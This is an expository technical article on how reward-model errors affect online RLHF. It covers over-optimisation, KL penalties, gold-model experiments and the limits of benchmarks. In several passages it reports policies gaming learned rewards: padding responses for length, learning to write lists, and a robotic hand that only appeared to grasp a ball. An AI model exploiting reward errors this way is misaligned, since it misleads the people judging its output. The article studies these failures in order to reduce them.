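# Imperfect reward models in online reinforcement learning from human feedback

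## Online RLHF and the two jobs of a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A person reads a prompt (a question or an instruction) and two of the model's responses, then picks the better response. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score well. In online RLHF, people keep comparing the language model's responses as it trains, and the reward model scores responses in their place between comparisons.

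A reward model stands in for human judges because human judgement is slow and expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare responses to 10,000 instructions, or about 30 cents a comparison, for *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. Training needs far more scores than that price allows. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system whose reward model scores 2,048 responses for every 64 comparisons sent to the labeller. A model fitted to a limited number of choices will be wrong about some of those responses. How much these errors matter depends on what the scores are used for.

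### From choices to scores

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, $\pi$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$, and sampling from those probabilities produces the text a user sees. A pairwise label records a prompt, two responses, and which response a person preferred. It doesn't include a score for either response or show how much better the preferred one was.

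To get from labels to scores, most researchers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2))}}$$

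When two responses have equal rewards, the person has a 50% chance of preferring each one. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance that the person prefers the response with the higher reward is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. Adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change these probabilities, so rewards have no natural zero, but a one-point gap always means a 73% chance.

The formula also makes labels random. If two responses differ by one point of reward, about 27 in 100 people will pick the worse one, so a single label is weak evidence. This is a strong assumption, because it gives everyone the same reward function and attributes all disagreement to chance. Disagreement is common. Dubois and colleagues found that a crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others on only 66% of pairs.

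A reward model $\hat r$ is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Researchers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice they minimise

$$L(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

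where $y^+$ is the response that the person preferred and $y^-$ the other one. A pair that the model scores one point the right way adds 0.31 to the sum, and one point the wrong way adds 1.31. The theoretical literature, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) for instance, treats the same step as a search through a fixed class of candidate reward functions.

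Fitting a useful reward model takes a fair number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size they tried did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The labels also constrain $\hat r$ only on the kinds of response that people compared, so its scores for other kinds are extrapolation.

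### What the policy maximises

RLHF does not ask for the highest reward at any price. It charges the policy for moving away from a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood after training on example answers. The standard objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average true reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The whole expression is the policy's *regularised value*, and the policy's *value gap* is how far this value falls below the best attainable one.

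The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy with a divergence of 10 has to average one point more reward than the reference policy to match it on the objective. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set $\beta$ to 0.0001 in their experiments, so even a divergence of 200 subtracts only 0.02 points. A "KL penalty" can therefore constrain the policy much more in one paper than in another. Asghari's team depart from the standard objective by penalising distance from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, so the reference point moves with the policy.

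Nobody can compute $J_\beta$ because nobody observes $r^*$. Training can instead maximise the same expression with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$, so the reward model's score serves as a *proxy reward*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses no separate reward model and adjusts the policy's probabilities directly on the labelled pairs.

### When people label, and whose responses

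*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into an offline form, which uses only a dataset collected beforehand, and an online form, which can collect more labels during training. Asghari and colleagues divide RLHF more finely.

In offline RLHF, the starting policy writes every response that people compare. The researchers fit one reward model to those labels and train the policy against it without collecting more labels. In periodic RLHF, also called iterated RLHF, people label responses from the latest policy, the researchers retrain the reward model and then the policy, and the cycle repeats. Asghari's team used 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons, per cycle, and each time retrained both models from their initial parameters on all the labels so far. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 1,000 prompts. Fully online RLHF shortens the period to a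 single batch. After every 64 labels, the researchers slightly adjust both the reward model and the policy, and the adjusted policy writes the next responses.

The timing of labeling matters mainly because it determines which model's responses people compare. In offline RLHF, training moves the policy away from the responses that people compared, and people do not label the new responses it produces.

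*Sample efficiency* means how few human comparisons a method needs to reach a given quality. Going online can improve it substantially. Asghari's best online method, which also chose its comparisons carefully, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF on 200,000. That tenfold saving was measured, while the thousandfold saving reported at a million labels comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

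Theoretical work more often uses *regret*, the sum of the value gaps of all the policies used during learning:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_t$ is the one in use at round $t$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average gap per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many rounds halve it. Regret adds up the gaps from every round, whereas a label count measures only how many labels it takes to reach a given quality. A method that shows people odd responses early on may therefore have higher regret but still need fewer labels overall.

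### Reward models that already exist

Few projects have to start without a reward model. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use *source reward models*, which existed before training began and were made for another purpose. A source reward model can come from an earlier round of training, or from a related task or language. A large language model can also act as a judge, and a good judge comes close to a person by some measures. In *AlpacaFarm*, the pool of prompted models agreed with the human majority on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a crowdworker.

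A source reward model can also be a simple rule such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with an expert's summary. ROUGE takes very little compute, but it will give nearly full marks to a summary that copies the expert's sentence and reverses its meaning by adding a "not". In their summarisation experiments, Huang and colleagues used ROUGE, a related similarity measure called BERTScore, and two language models larger than the one being trained. They scored a response by the log-probability each language model assigned to it. Their method isn't told in advance which of these sources are good.

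### Guide and objective

Huang's team distinguish their work from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the policy's objective is to satisfy a reward model that substitutes for human judgement. They instead use the reward model as a guide, so that the policy learns more quickly what people themselves prefer.

A reward model used as a guide affects which responses people label. It may help choose the prompts, the policy that writes the responses, or the pair that a person sees. Human labels still decide what the policy learns. Asghari and colleagues give a small example with a prompt that asks whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. They sampled sixteen responses and measured how much a hundred variants of their reward model differed on each possible pair. The variants differed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a human choice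 would provide almost no information. They differed most on "positive" and "Neutral.", so that pair is the most useful to label.

As an objective, the reward model supplies the scores that the policy maximises. No person sees the responses before training uses those scores.

Suppose a reward model scores long responses one point too high. If it is used to select responses for people to compare, they will see too many long ones. Where length adds nothing, people will choose the long response about half the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices will lose the extra point. Correcting the error uses some labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, selection affects which comparisons people see but not the odds that they prefer either response in a given comparison, so a skewed selection does not by itself skew the labels.

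When the same reward model is used as an objective, it adds a full point for padding, as much as it would for a real improvement that 73% of people would notice. The policy grows wordier while its true reward stays flat or drops, and no new evidence contradicts the score until people next label responses, which never happens in offline RLHF.

A guide's errors do little harm only if good responses reach the labellers at least some of the time. If the guide keeps some kind of good response from them altogether, they cannot correct the error, and labelling more responses chosen in the same way will not help.

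Many systems give both jobs to one reward model. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), an ensemble of reward models votes on the best of twenty responses to each prompt. When the votes are scattered, an outside labeller compares two of the responses. Otherwise the ensemble labels a pair itself. The policy trains by DPO on both kinds of label, but the ensemble never retrains on its own labels, since that would entrench its mistakes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AERO used 31,500 outside labels where ordinary online DPO used 64,000, and it finished with the higher win rate according to a separate judge. In a test on another small model, sending the same proportion of prompts to the labeller at random gave worse results at every label budget, so the ensemble's votes do help to identify which prompts need outside labels.

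But this arrangement fails when all the members share an error. Their votes agree, so the prompt never reaches the labeller, who could have caught the error, and the policy trains on the wrong label.

### The gold-reward-model experiment

Measuring the effect of a reward model's errors requires the true reward, which nobody has for human preferences. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human labels, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this *gold reward model* to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. Because the gold model can score any response, they could compare proxy and "true" reward throughout optimisation. The "true" reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising,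 a pattern called over-optimisation.

The gold model is deliberately larger than the learned reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap mimics the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture fully. The design has since become standard. Wolf's team used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and learned reward models with 70 million and 160 million. In Asghari's experiments, the simulated labeller is built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy.

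Its weakness is that the labeller is a model and lacks the inconsistency of people. Gao's gold model always prefers the response with the higher score, whereas under the Bradley-Terry formula a response that scores one point higher is preferred only about 73% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also use a deterministic labeller and list it among their limitations, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences vary more than a model's. Consistent labels should be easier to learn from, so such experiments probably underestimate how many labels would be needed from real people.

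Dubois and colleagues found that consistent labels can hide the harm from too much optimisation. A label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for human labellers and 10% of the time for a single GPT-4 prompt. Policies trained on human labels improved for a while and then got worse as optimisation continued, but policies trained on the GPT-4 labels did not get worse. A researcher who had only the GPT-4 results would have concluded that training could safely run much longer. The decline returned when the team used thirteen differently prompted annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

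Other researchers also add randomness to the labels. *InfoRM* (2024) trains its reward models on data with 25% label noise, and Asghari's labeller draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. But random flips have no pattern, while disagreements between people with different tastes may well have one. Inconsistent labels also can't be the whole cause of the decline, since Gao's team saw the decline with a fully consistent labeller. A gold-model experiment can get the shape of the curve right and still put the peak in the wrong place.

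Comparisons between methods seem less affected by the substitution. Across eleven systems, the ranking in Dubois's noisy simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking in the human-based evaluation. Gao and colleagues note two further limits. Reward models tend to resemble one another, so a small one may imitate a gold model more easily than it would a person. People also sometimes choose a response that only looks right, as in an early experiment where a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A gold reward model cannot reproduce that failure, because its preferences are correct by definition.

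## Which reward errors matter, and how they are measured

A reward error is a difference between the proxy reward $\hat r(x,y)$ and the true reward $r^*(x,y)$ for a particular response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't count as an error. A learned reward model makes some error on nearly every response. Researchers usually summarize these errors with one number, such as their average size or the share of comparisons that the model gets wrong.

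A reward model's average error leaves out most of what determines the outcome of training. Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt correctly except for one bad answer, where it is off by three points. The average size of the error is the same whether that score is too high or too low, but the effect on training differs. If the score is too high, the bad answer may outscore everything else, and training will push the policy towards it. If it is too low, training will avoid an answer that it should avoid anyway.

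### Ranking accuracy

The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled examples in which the reward model gives the preferred response the highest score:

$$\text{Acc}(\hat r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)>\max_k \hat r(x_i,y_{i,k}^-)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and $k$ runs over the rejected responses. With one rejected response, guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, sets three rejected responses against each correct one for most of its questions, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Ranking accuracy is popular because it needs only labels.

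Accuracy on preference pairs ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a preferred response that scores a hundredth of a point higher counts as much as one that scores five points higher. It also gives every mistake the same weight, regardless of its effect on training. The result also depends on whose responses are tested. During training, the reward model scores only the policy's responses, while a benchmark's responses usually come from other models.

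Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of responses can matter in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They trained five reward models for the same policy and varied how many of the training pairs the policy had written. The reward model trained only on the policy's own responses ranked 66% of the policy's pairs correctly and 63% of pairs from a public dataset. The one trained only on the public dataset ranked 59% of the policy's pairs correctly and 76% of the dataset's. A benchmark built from that dataset would therefore favour the reward model that is worse at scoring this policy. Training with reward models of this kind gave poor results, and true reward tended to be falling by the end. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), however, reports results suggesting that accuracy can track the trained policy's quality well even when it is measured on responses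 from other models.

### Low average error and high regret

Measuring the size of errors instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, state the general result that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret here is the shortfall of the final policy, not a sum over rounds.

A reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about rare responses, because the average weights each response by how often it appears in the data. If responses appear with probability $D(y)$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on one response can be as large as $\varepsilon/D(y)$. Suppose one kind of response makes up one in 10,000 training examples, and the reward model scores it ten points too high and everything else correctly. The average error is only 0.001. But a policy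 that maximises the proxy reward can produce this kind of response every time, and the average error on its output is then ten points.

For a fixed dataset that covers every response, a small enough $\varepsilon$ guarantees low regret. This guarantee has little practical use for language models, which can produce so many responses that almost all of them are missing from any dataset. A KL penalty discourages shifting toward rare responses, but reward errors can outweigh the penalty if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not rare enough.

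This worst case shows that a policy could end up on the overrated response, but not that training would take it there.

### Where training moves the policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out where training does take the policy, in a setting simple enough for proofs. There is one prompt and a finite list of responses. In the main case, each response $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, and the policy turns logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, $\pi(y)=e^{\theta_y}/\sum_z e^{\theta_z}$. Training is gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient ascent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. It maximises the average proxy reward $V=\sum_y \pi(y)\hat r(y)$, with no KL penalty. Each logit then changes at the rate

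$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-V\big)$$

A response's logit rises if its score exceeds the policy's current average and falls if it is lower. The speed depends on both the size of this gap and the response's current probability, $\pi(y)$. The factor $\pi(y)$ comes from the softmax formula, so it remains even when training uses every response at once instead of sampling. A likely response's logit can therefore rise faster than a rare response's, even if the rare response scores much further above average.

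One setting that Shang's team simulated shows the effect. The policy has five possible responses: the best, a mediocre one, and three bad ones. The table gives each logit's initial rate of change when the proxy reward is correct and when it wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with correct scores | Rate with mediocre scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
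| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, the average starts at $0.05 + 0.40 - 0.45 = 0$. The mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best response's, and since probabilities must sum to one, the best response becomes less likely. After 100 steps at the learning rate of 0.1 that the team used, the mediocre response has a probability of about 93% and the best response has about 1.5%. Training has stalled by this point because the average reward is close to 0.8, which leaves little to push the policy away from the mediocre response, and the best response is too rare to gain quickly.

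With the wrong score, the average score starts at −0.9 and only the best response is above it. After 100 steps, that response has a probability of over 50%. But the average true reward is then only about 0.4, compared with 0.7 under correct scores, because the policy has moved away from a decent response and hasn't yet finished moving to the best one. The run with the wrong score reaches a higher average true reward than the other run only after roughly 120 steps, so anyone who stopped at step 100 would conclude that the error was harmful.

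The team prove that the time lost to stalling can grow without limit as the best response's starting probability, $\pi_0(y^*)$, approaches zero. With correct scores, the time to get close to the best reward grows at least as fast as $\pi_0(y^*)^{-14/13}$. With the mediocre response scored low, it grows no faster than $\pi_0(y^*)^{-1}$. These exponents are so close that at a starting probability of one in a million, the two expressions differ by a factor of about three, before constants. The proof also requires the bad responses to start with a combined probability of at most 8% at these rewards, but in the example they start with 45%. The simulation is therefore better evidence for a large effect than the theorem is.

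### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward. The most familiar harmful error gives a bad response a higher score than the best one, so maximising the proxy leads to the bad response. An error can also do harm when the best response still has the top score. In the example, suppose that the response scored 0.8 is really worth −1. The policy will stall on it for a long time because it started out more likely than the best response.

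A wrong score is usually harmless if it lies below the policy's initial average. The average proxy reward never falls under gradient flow, so a response that starts below it stays below it and becomes less likely. Scoring one of the bad responses at −0.4 instead of −1 would change little. The exception is an error that pushes a response deserving the top score below the average, because the policy then won't learn to produce that response.

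A wrong score is also benign if the response is very unlikely at the start, at least for a while. The proof compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward, and bounds the difference between the resulting policies up to a time $T$. To keep the difference below $\epsilon$, the wrongly scored responses must have a combined starting probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10T}}$$

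where $\Delta$ is the largest error. This requirement tightens very quickly. At $T=1$, or ten steps in the example, the exponential factor is about 22,000. At $T=10$ it is about $10^{43}$. A single long response may well be that improbable, but the bound applies to all the wrongly scored responses together, and a fault such as rewarding flattery affects a great many.

A rare response can therefore still matter under long optimisation. If it is the only response with a high score, its probability grows slowly at first and then quickly. It eventually reaches 50% even when it starts at one in a thousand, though this takes about forty times as long as starting at one in twenty. The theory has no KL term, which might prevent the probability from rising that far.

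The beneficial error is a low score for a mediocre response that is more likely than the best one. The example gives each response its own logit, but in a real language model, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang's team extend the analysis to this case. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, progress towards the mediocre one can raise the probability of the best one too. When they are very similar, the policy may need the reward for the mediocre response to reach the best one at all. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall gets longer and may become permanent. A low score could therefore help if the mediocre response is a polite evasion, but hurt if it is a good draft of an excellent answer.

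They also tested stalling on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt carried two extra instructions, such as to start with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, the policy could end up learning only the easier one. When it gave a point only for following both, the policy learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. All-or-nothing scoring avoids the stall but only works if training happens to sample some fully correct responses. With certain other pairs, the policy learned both instructions quickly from half-points, even though one was much easier at the start, so starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward is better.

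### Accurate reward models that make training slow

The errors above concern scores that are wrong. A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training, as Razin and colleagues show. The property that matters here is *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to produce:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

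If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, shifting probability between them hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero and training is slow. Razin's team prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Unlike the theory of stalling, this result covers ordinary language-model policies and allows for a KL penalty.

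Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates good proofs from excellent ones may give the same low score to everything a weak policy writes. It would be useful for training a strong policy but nearly useless for a weak one. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy cannot reflect this difference.

In their main experiment, an existing reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the true reward. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on the true reward, on the five learned reward models described above, and on a flattened version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. On a common scale, the reward variance was 0.11 for the flattened version, 0.26 for the true reward and 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models. Although the flattened version was perfectly accurate, training on it raised the true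 reward much more slowly than training on learned models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative figure is weak evidence because it comes from six reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy,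 but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

Starting variance does not predict stalling either. In the five-response example, it is 0.82 with correct scores and 0.19 with the mediocre response marked down, so choosing the run with the higher starting variance would mean choosing the one that stalls. The variance in that run collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre response.

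These results concern a reward model used as an objective. Some guides only have to pick the best of several responses that the policy has already written. A perfectly accurate reward model can't be improved on for that task, even if its scores are very close together.

### A measure that discounts harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues turned their categories into a modified ranking accuracy called *harm-aware accuracy*. It also counts an example as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, even when the preferred response scores lower still. Training would move the policy away from the rejected responses anyway, so the wrong ranking should do little damage. Estimating the average took ten sampled responses per prompt, which is little compute compared with a training run.

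They trained four small language models with each of thirteen reward models, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from their published results. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on that measure.

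| Policy | Correlation, ranking accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain lost, ranking accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The new measure helps for the two Llama models. For OLMo, the correlation stays negative, and selecting a reward model with the new measure gives a worse choice. For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical because almost every example gets the same result under both. With only thirteen reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these does. The team found similar trends with a second dataset, a different stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge. Giving less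 weight to unlikely responses, as the theory would suggest, didn't consistently help.

Both measures can miss a large failure, as they did with InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. This reward model ranked 83% of the pairs correctly, about average for the thirteen tested, and gave OLMo the largest gain. But it reduced the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.9 points, while the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. The GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model to the untrained one less than 1% of the time. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was still 85%, higher than that of four reward models that worked well.

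### Whether benchmarks predict the trained policy

A public leaderboard gives a developer even less evidence for choosing a reward model, because its prompts and responses differ from those in training. How well a leaderboard score predicts performance also depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several responses, sixteen in this study, and the reward model picks one. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

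Malik's team then used seventeen reward models as objectives for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and the same policy trained by DPO on comparable data reached 60.3. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models. But all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on it produced policies about as good as the DPO one, provided that they started from the same language model as the policy and their training prompts came from the same source as the policy's. Results dropped sharply when either condition was not met, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then failed to improve the policy at all. The team advises developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

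*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench, released in 2024, went with worse results after RLHF, which may be because developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores follow reward-model quality overall, but that a higher score doesn't necessarily give a better policy. In its experiments, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable.

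Shang and colleagues found a negative correlation across their policies between accuracy and the gain in true reward when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 examples instead of the training prompts. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward did score low on the benchmark, at 39.0, but a reward model that produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies scored even lower, at 30.6. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks.

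*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

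They attribute this to RRM-32B often choosing the right response for the wrong reason. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such scores can learn to write lists. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini. The reason a model writes also may not be what produced its choice.

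The team also trained reward models to match the reference reasons as well as the labels. For a 14-billion-parameter reward model, this cut the share of mismatched reasons on one benchmark from 47% to 29%, while ranking accuracy rose by less than one point. Despite this small gain in accuracy, policies trained with these reward models improved consistently across the team's tests.

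## What the KL penalty does to a reward error

The KL penalty is the standard defence against a wrong reward model, but each step of the argument for it holds only under some conditions. The first step is that the reward model should be accurate on text like the reference policy's, because people labelled responses that this policy wrote. The second is that a policy with a small divergence from the reference policy still writes such text, so the reward it gains should be genuine. The exact solution of the penalised objective helps to show when each step holds.

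### The policy that the penalty selects

Take one prompt $x$ and a policy that maximises the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score and then rescaling:

$$\pi_\beta(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

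Taking logarithms gives $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for $\hat r$ in the objective, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so the candidate is the unique best policy. DPO is derived from the same formula.

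Suppose the reward model scores one response too high by $e$. Under the formula, this error multiplies the odds of that response by $\exp(e/\beta)$. An error of one point multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.0001$, the value Wolf and colleagues used, an error of only a thousandth of a point multiplies the odds by about 22,000, although training may stop long before it reaches the optimum. A real difference in quality has the same effect on the odds as an error of the same size, so changing $\beta$ strengthens or weakens both effects together.

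The penalty is larger for responses that are less likely under the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same response $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ from the reference policy, measured in nats (natural-log units). For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for always producing that response is 1.4 points, so a reward overestimate of two points would more than offset it.

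### Three responses

The table applies the formula to a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2. The last column shows what the average true reward would be if the reward model also scored C correctly.

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | True reward without the error |
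|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.790 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.678 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0.699 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| 0.7 | 0.318 | 0.615 | 0.066 | 0.12 | 0.759 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.131 | 0.32 | 0.873 | 0.612 | 0.702 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.125 | 0.640 | 2.47 | 1.577 | 0.297 | 0.825 |

With a strong penalty, the policy improves despite the error. Training mostly moves probability from B to A, because C starts out rare. As $\beta$ falls, the odds of C grow much faster than those of A, and the true reward drops below its starting value while the proxy reward keeps rising. The error lowers the true reward by 0.02 points at $\beta=1$ and by 0.53 at $\beta=0.25$.

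As $1/\beta$ increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards over the current policy's responses. At the reference policy the two rewards have a correlation of 0.62, so optimising the proxy at first raises the average true reward. The correlation falls to zero at the turning point, near $\beta=0.72$, and is negative for smaller $\beta$. Checking the reward model on the reference policy's responses would have missed this problem, because the correlation there is positive.

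Even at large $\beta$, whether the policy improves on the reference depends on whether one counts the KL penalty. At $\beta=1$ the regularised value is 0.575, lower than the reference policy's 0.595, because the policy has moved so far towards C that the penalty exceeds the gain in true reward.

### Whether a small divergence keeps the error small

The argument for the penalty assumes that a reward model with small errors on the reference policy's responses will also have small errors on those of a nearby policy. An inequality in Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes this precise. Let $h(y)$ be the absolute error on response $y$. For every $\lambda>0$,

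$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

In the three-response example at $\beta=0.25$, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives an upper bound of 1.35 on the average error, which is actually 1.28. The inequality is useful only if the average of $e^{\lambda h}$ over the reference policy's responses is finite and not too large. That average gives enormous weight to rare, very large errors.

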